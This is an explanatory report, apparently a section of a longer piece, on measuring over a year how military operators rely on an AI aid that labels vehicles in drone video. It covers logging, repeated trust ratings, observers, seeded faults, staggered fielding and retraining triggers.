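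*Should you Rely on That AI?*, from the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), recommends testing throughout a system's life and collecting data inside the software that operators already use. ARLIS held a workshop on the subject in January 2021. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* that traditional human-factors methods need adapting for deployed systems that require continuing evaluation.

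| Text | Does it call for measuring operators again after fielding? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense manual, December 2024 | Implied | Yes, with exceptions |
| Department of Defense guidebook, February 2025 | Test plans should consider it | No |
| Department of Defense guidebook, September 2025 | Implied at most | No |
| National Academies | Yes | No |
| Razin and Alexander | Yes | No |
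| ARLIS | Yes, through passive data collection | No |
| Helmer and colleagues | Implied by involving users throughout a system's life | No |

### Logging acceptance, checking and overrides

Suppose a unit of 24 operators watches drone video with an aid that marks vehicles and labels them as tanks, trucks or civilian cars. Each operator stands 15 watches a month and handles about 200 labels per watch, so the unit handles about 72,000 labels a month. The aid is right 99.5 per cent of the time.

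For each label, the software could record:

- the time, the operator's code and the version of the aid
- the label and the aid's stated confidence in it
- which other information the operator opened, such as a thermal image or an earlier frame, and for how long
- whether the operator accepted, changed or ignored the label
- the right answer, if anyone later establishes it

ARLIS favours this kind of passive collection because it doesn't disrupt the operator. The last item is the hardest to collect, because reviewing a random sample of accepted labels would find very few missed errors. The aid makes about 360 errors a month. If operators catch 80 per cent of them, 72 remain among nearly 72,000 accepted labels, or about one in 1,000, so a random sample of 300 would usually contain none.

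Analysts would find more errors by reviewing suspicious cases, such as labels with low confidence or labels that a later report contradicts. But that sample would not be representative, because it would omit errors that the aid made with high confidence and nobody reported. Evaluators can therefore use the log to measure how much operators check, but they need another way to measure how often operators miss errors.

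### Short, repeated ratings

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tried a trust rating that people can enter while they work. Fourteen pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four drones against enemy air defences from an F-16 simulator. An aid advised them whether each of five radar signals was a real target or a decoy. They could rate their trust from 1 to 5 at any time on a tablet in the cockpit, and the rating box blinked if they had not used it for 45 seconds.

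Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.82 in missions where the aid's advice was good or began well, and 2.37 where it was bad or began badly. The ratings therefore reflected large differences in reliability, but such a scale might not show a fall from 99.5 to 98 per cent.

Scielzo and Lin found no significant link between these ratings and how well people performed. Scores on a longer questionnaire, given after each mission, did rise with accuracy in identifying targets (a correlation of 0.41). But good advice could have raised both trust and accuracy, so this does not show that trusting people performed better. CAE, the simulation and training company that employs Scielzo and Lin, funded the study.

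Prompting an operator every 45 seconds would mean 640 prompts in an eight-hour watch. Over a year, it is more realistic to ask one question at the end of each watch and give a longer questionnaire every few months. Evaluators could also ask how many of the next 1,000 labels the operator expects to be wrong. Unlike a trust rating, the answer can be compared directly with the aid's actual error rate, which is about five per 1,000.

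Physiological sensors are harder to use in the field. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the participants' wireless wristbands, and the researchers lost much of the data. An armoured vehicle could cause the same problem.

### Observers in the unit

The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to develop ways to measure trust in AI, including AI weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected as part of this work from 114 soldiers at six events, including a tabletop wargame, a virtual battlefield and live firing by a drone and a four-legged robot.

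For one exercise, researchers spent a month with soldiers, starting before they trained on the new equipment. The soldiers then fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks. They wore audio recorders and body cameras, and some filled in trust questionnaires before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions.

This study is a useful precedent for following military operators over several weeks, but it ended before the systems entered service. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing the recordings when they published. Their purpose-built questionnaire also needs revision, because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once, and the answers did not relate to one another as they should in a measure of trust.

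Observers can explain log entries that would otherwise be misleading. If the log shows that an operator opened no other information, the operator may have skipped the check or may have asked a colleague who was already looking at the vehicle. Observers may also make operators more careful, an effect evaluators can estimate by comparing log entries from the observer's visits with those from the weeks before and after.

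Classification restricts what observers can share. Some of the centre's group discussions took place in a classified space, so staff had to screen the transcripts for sensitive information. Records from a real unit would be even more sensitive, because an enemy could use a list of the aid's errors that crews miss to learn how to hide. The raw data would have to stay on a classified network, and outside researchers might see only summaries.

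### Seeded faults

Airport security offers a precedent for planting errors during normal work. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. Managers can track over months how many of these images screeners catch, without anyone having to carry a weapon through the checkpoint.

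The method mainly tests whether screeners can find a threat themselves. To test reliance, evaluators also have to plant wrong advice, such as a civilian car that the aid labels as a tank. Because the artificial threats make targets more common, screeners' scores may overstate how well they would do without the programme.

A wrong label is much more dangerous in a military unit, because someone might act on it. A unit could reduce the danger with a few rules:

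- Evaluators add recorded or simulated vehicles to the video and never change the label of a real one.
- The software stops any report about an artificial vehicle from leaving the operator's console.
- A message reveals the fault as soon as the operator decides, or after 30 seconds.
- The officer in charge can switch the faults off at any time, and they stay off whenever weapons are ready to fire.

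A deliberately inserted fault could distract an operator from something real, so evaluators should use a simulator if the unit is in combat. Switching the faults off during dangerous periods also means the results mostly describe quiet watches, so evaluators would need simulator sessions to learn how crews perform when busy.

Operators might also start to dismiss real errors as tests. This is less likely if most errors are real. Each operator in the example sees about 15 real errors a month, and adding two artificial ones would lower the aid's apparent reliability only from 99.5 to about 99.4 per cent.

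### Staggered fielding

If every unit receives an aid on the same day, evaluators cannot easily separate the effects of experience from those of the season, the enemy's tactics or a new version of the software. They can do so better if units receive it at different times, in a random order. This table shows how many months each unit has used the aid:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
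|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 |
| Unit B | No aid | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Unit C | No aid | No aid | 1–3 | 4–6 |
| Unit D | No aid | No aid | No aid | 1–3 |

Suppose Unit A catches fewer of the aid's errors than Unit D in the last quarter, although both use the same version of it and face the same enemy. Long use could be the reason, but Unit A might also have been weaker from the start, so evaluators should compare how each unit did in its own first three months.

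The same arrangement provides a comparison group for detecting trust carryover. If engineers release a new version on 1 July, Units A and B will already be accustomed to the old one, while Unit C will start with the new one.

Commanders may object to waiting nine months for a useful aid, but production and training often delay some units anyway. When they do, choosing the order at random does little harm. The February guidebook already recommends fielding in phases to reduce risk. In wartime, the units in greatest need would probably get the aid first, which would make comparisons between units less reliable.

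### A year with a target-recognition aid

The unit with the drone video could follow this schedule:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the start | Operators label recorded video without the aid. The commander and evaluators agree which checks each kind of label requires. |
| Every watch | The software logs each label and what the operator does with it. Operators rate their trust once, at the end. |
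| Every month | Each operator meets two seeded faults at random times. Analysts establish the right answer for 300 randomly chosen labels, to estimate the aid's reliability. |
| Every three months | Operators complete a longer questionnaire, and an observer spends a week with the unit. |
| Every update | Evaluators replay recorded video through both versions and list the new errors. |
| End of the year | Operators label another set of recorded video without the aid. |

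The two sessions without the aid show whether operators have lost the skill of recognising vehicles themselves.

The unit's operators are shown seeded faults 576 times in the year. If three operators on different watches see each fault within a few days, evaluators need 192 different faults. People outside the unit should try the faults first to establish how hard they are to spot, and evaluators should then spread them randomly over the year. Otherwise, an apparent decline in detection could mean only that the later faults were harder.

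#### Updates and staff changes

It is better to record the software version beside every label and compare the weeks before and after each update than to freeze the software for a year. Freezing it would make the results easier to interpret, but would deny operators improvements and security fixes. For a month after an update, the seeded faults should include both errors new to the updated version and errors that both versions make. According to the manual, testers should also support the ability to return to an earlier version. The unit should do so if the new errors prove too dangerous.

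Staff changes can hide a decline in fault detection. Suppose 16 operators stay all year, and the share of faults they catch falls from 85 to 70 per cent. Eight others leave, and their replacements catch 85 per cent. The unit's average is then 75 per cent, which understates the decline among the operators who stayed. Evaluators should therefore report results by how many watches each person has stood with the aid. After an update, new arrivals who never used the old version can also serve as a comparison group.

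#### What should trigger retraining?

Evaluators and the commander should agree on the triggers before the year starts, so that nobody can explain away a bad result afterwards. The unit meets 144 seeded faults each quarter. If it catches 85 per cent in the first quarter, a fall to 75 per cent would be just large enough to distinguish from chance, provided that the results were independent. But each operator contributes six results, so they are not fully independent, and 70 per cent would be a safer trigger. The commander also needs a minimum standard from the start, because a unit that catches only half the faults in its first quarter needs help even if it never gets worse.

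The right response depends on what else has changed:

| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Operators check less and catch fewer faults | Complacency, or too little time | If workload has not risen, retrain with practice on the aid's errors. Otherwise, reduce the workload. |
| Operators check as much but catch fewer faults | They look without noticing, or have lost skill | Practise recognising vehicles without the aid, and improve the display. |
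| Operators check less but catch as many faults | They have learned which labels to check | Continue monitoring, without retraining. |
| Only experienced operators miss the new version's errors | Trust carryover | Show them examples of the new errors. |
| Operators override more correct labels | Distrust | Confirm that the aid is still reliable, then show them its recent results. |

These triggers should apply to the unit, not to individuals. An operator who catches 85 per cent of faults in the long run has a 22 per cent chance of missing at least two of the six faults in a quarter. If two misses led to retraining, about five of the 24 operators would be retrained every quarter because of bad luck alone.

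Operators may also fear that commanders will use the log against them. They could protect themselves by opening every image without examining it. The log would then show perfect checking and be useless. Evaluators outside the chain of command should therefore hold the list that links codes to names. Commanders should see only group results and agree not to use the data for promotion or discipline. Operators are more likely to trust these protections if they can see their own records and know what others see.

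#### Cost and the effect of the study itself

Reviewing 300 labels a month at five minutes each would take an analyst 25 hours, or 50 hours in total if two people judged each label independently. Creating and testing the 192 faults would probably cost more. ARLIS points out that contractors are usually responsible for a military system's performance only until it enters service, so a year-long study needs a budget that continues after that. A unit with less money could drop the observer and review fewer labels, but if it also dropped the seeded faults, it would learn little about missed errors.

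The seeded faults may make operators check more. To estimate this effect, evaluators could seed faults in a second unit of the same size only in the first and last months. With 48 faults per unit in the last month, the comparison would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 25 percentage points. If regular seeded faults keep operators alert, the first unit has a good reason to continue them after the study.
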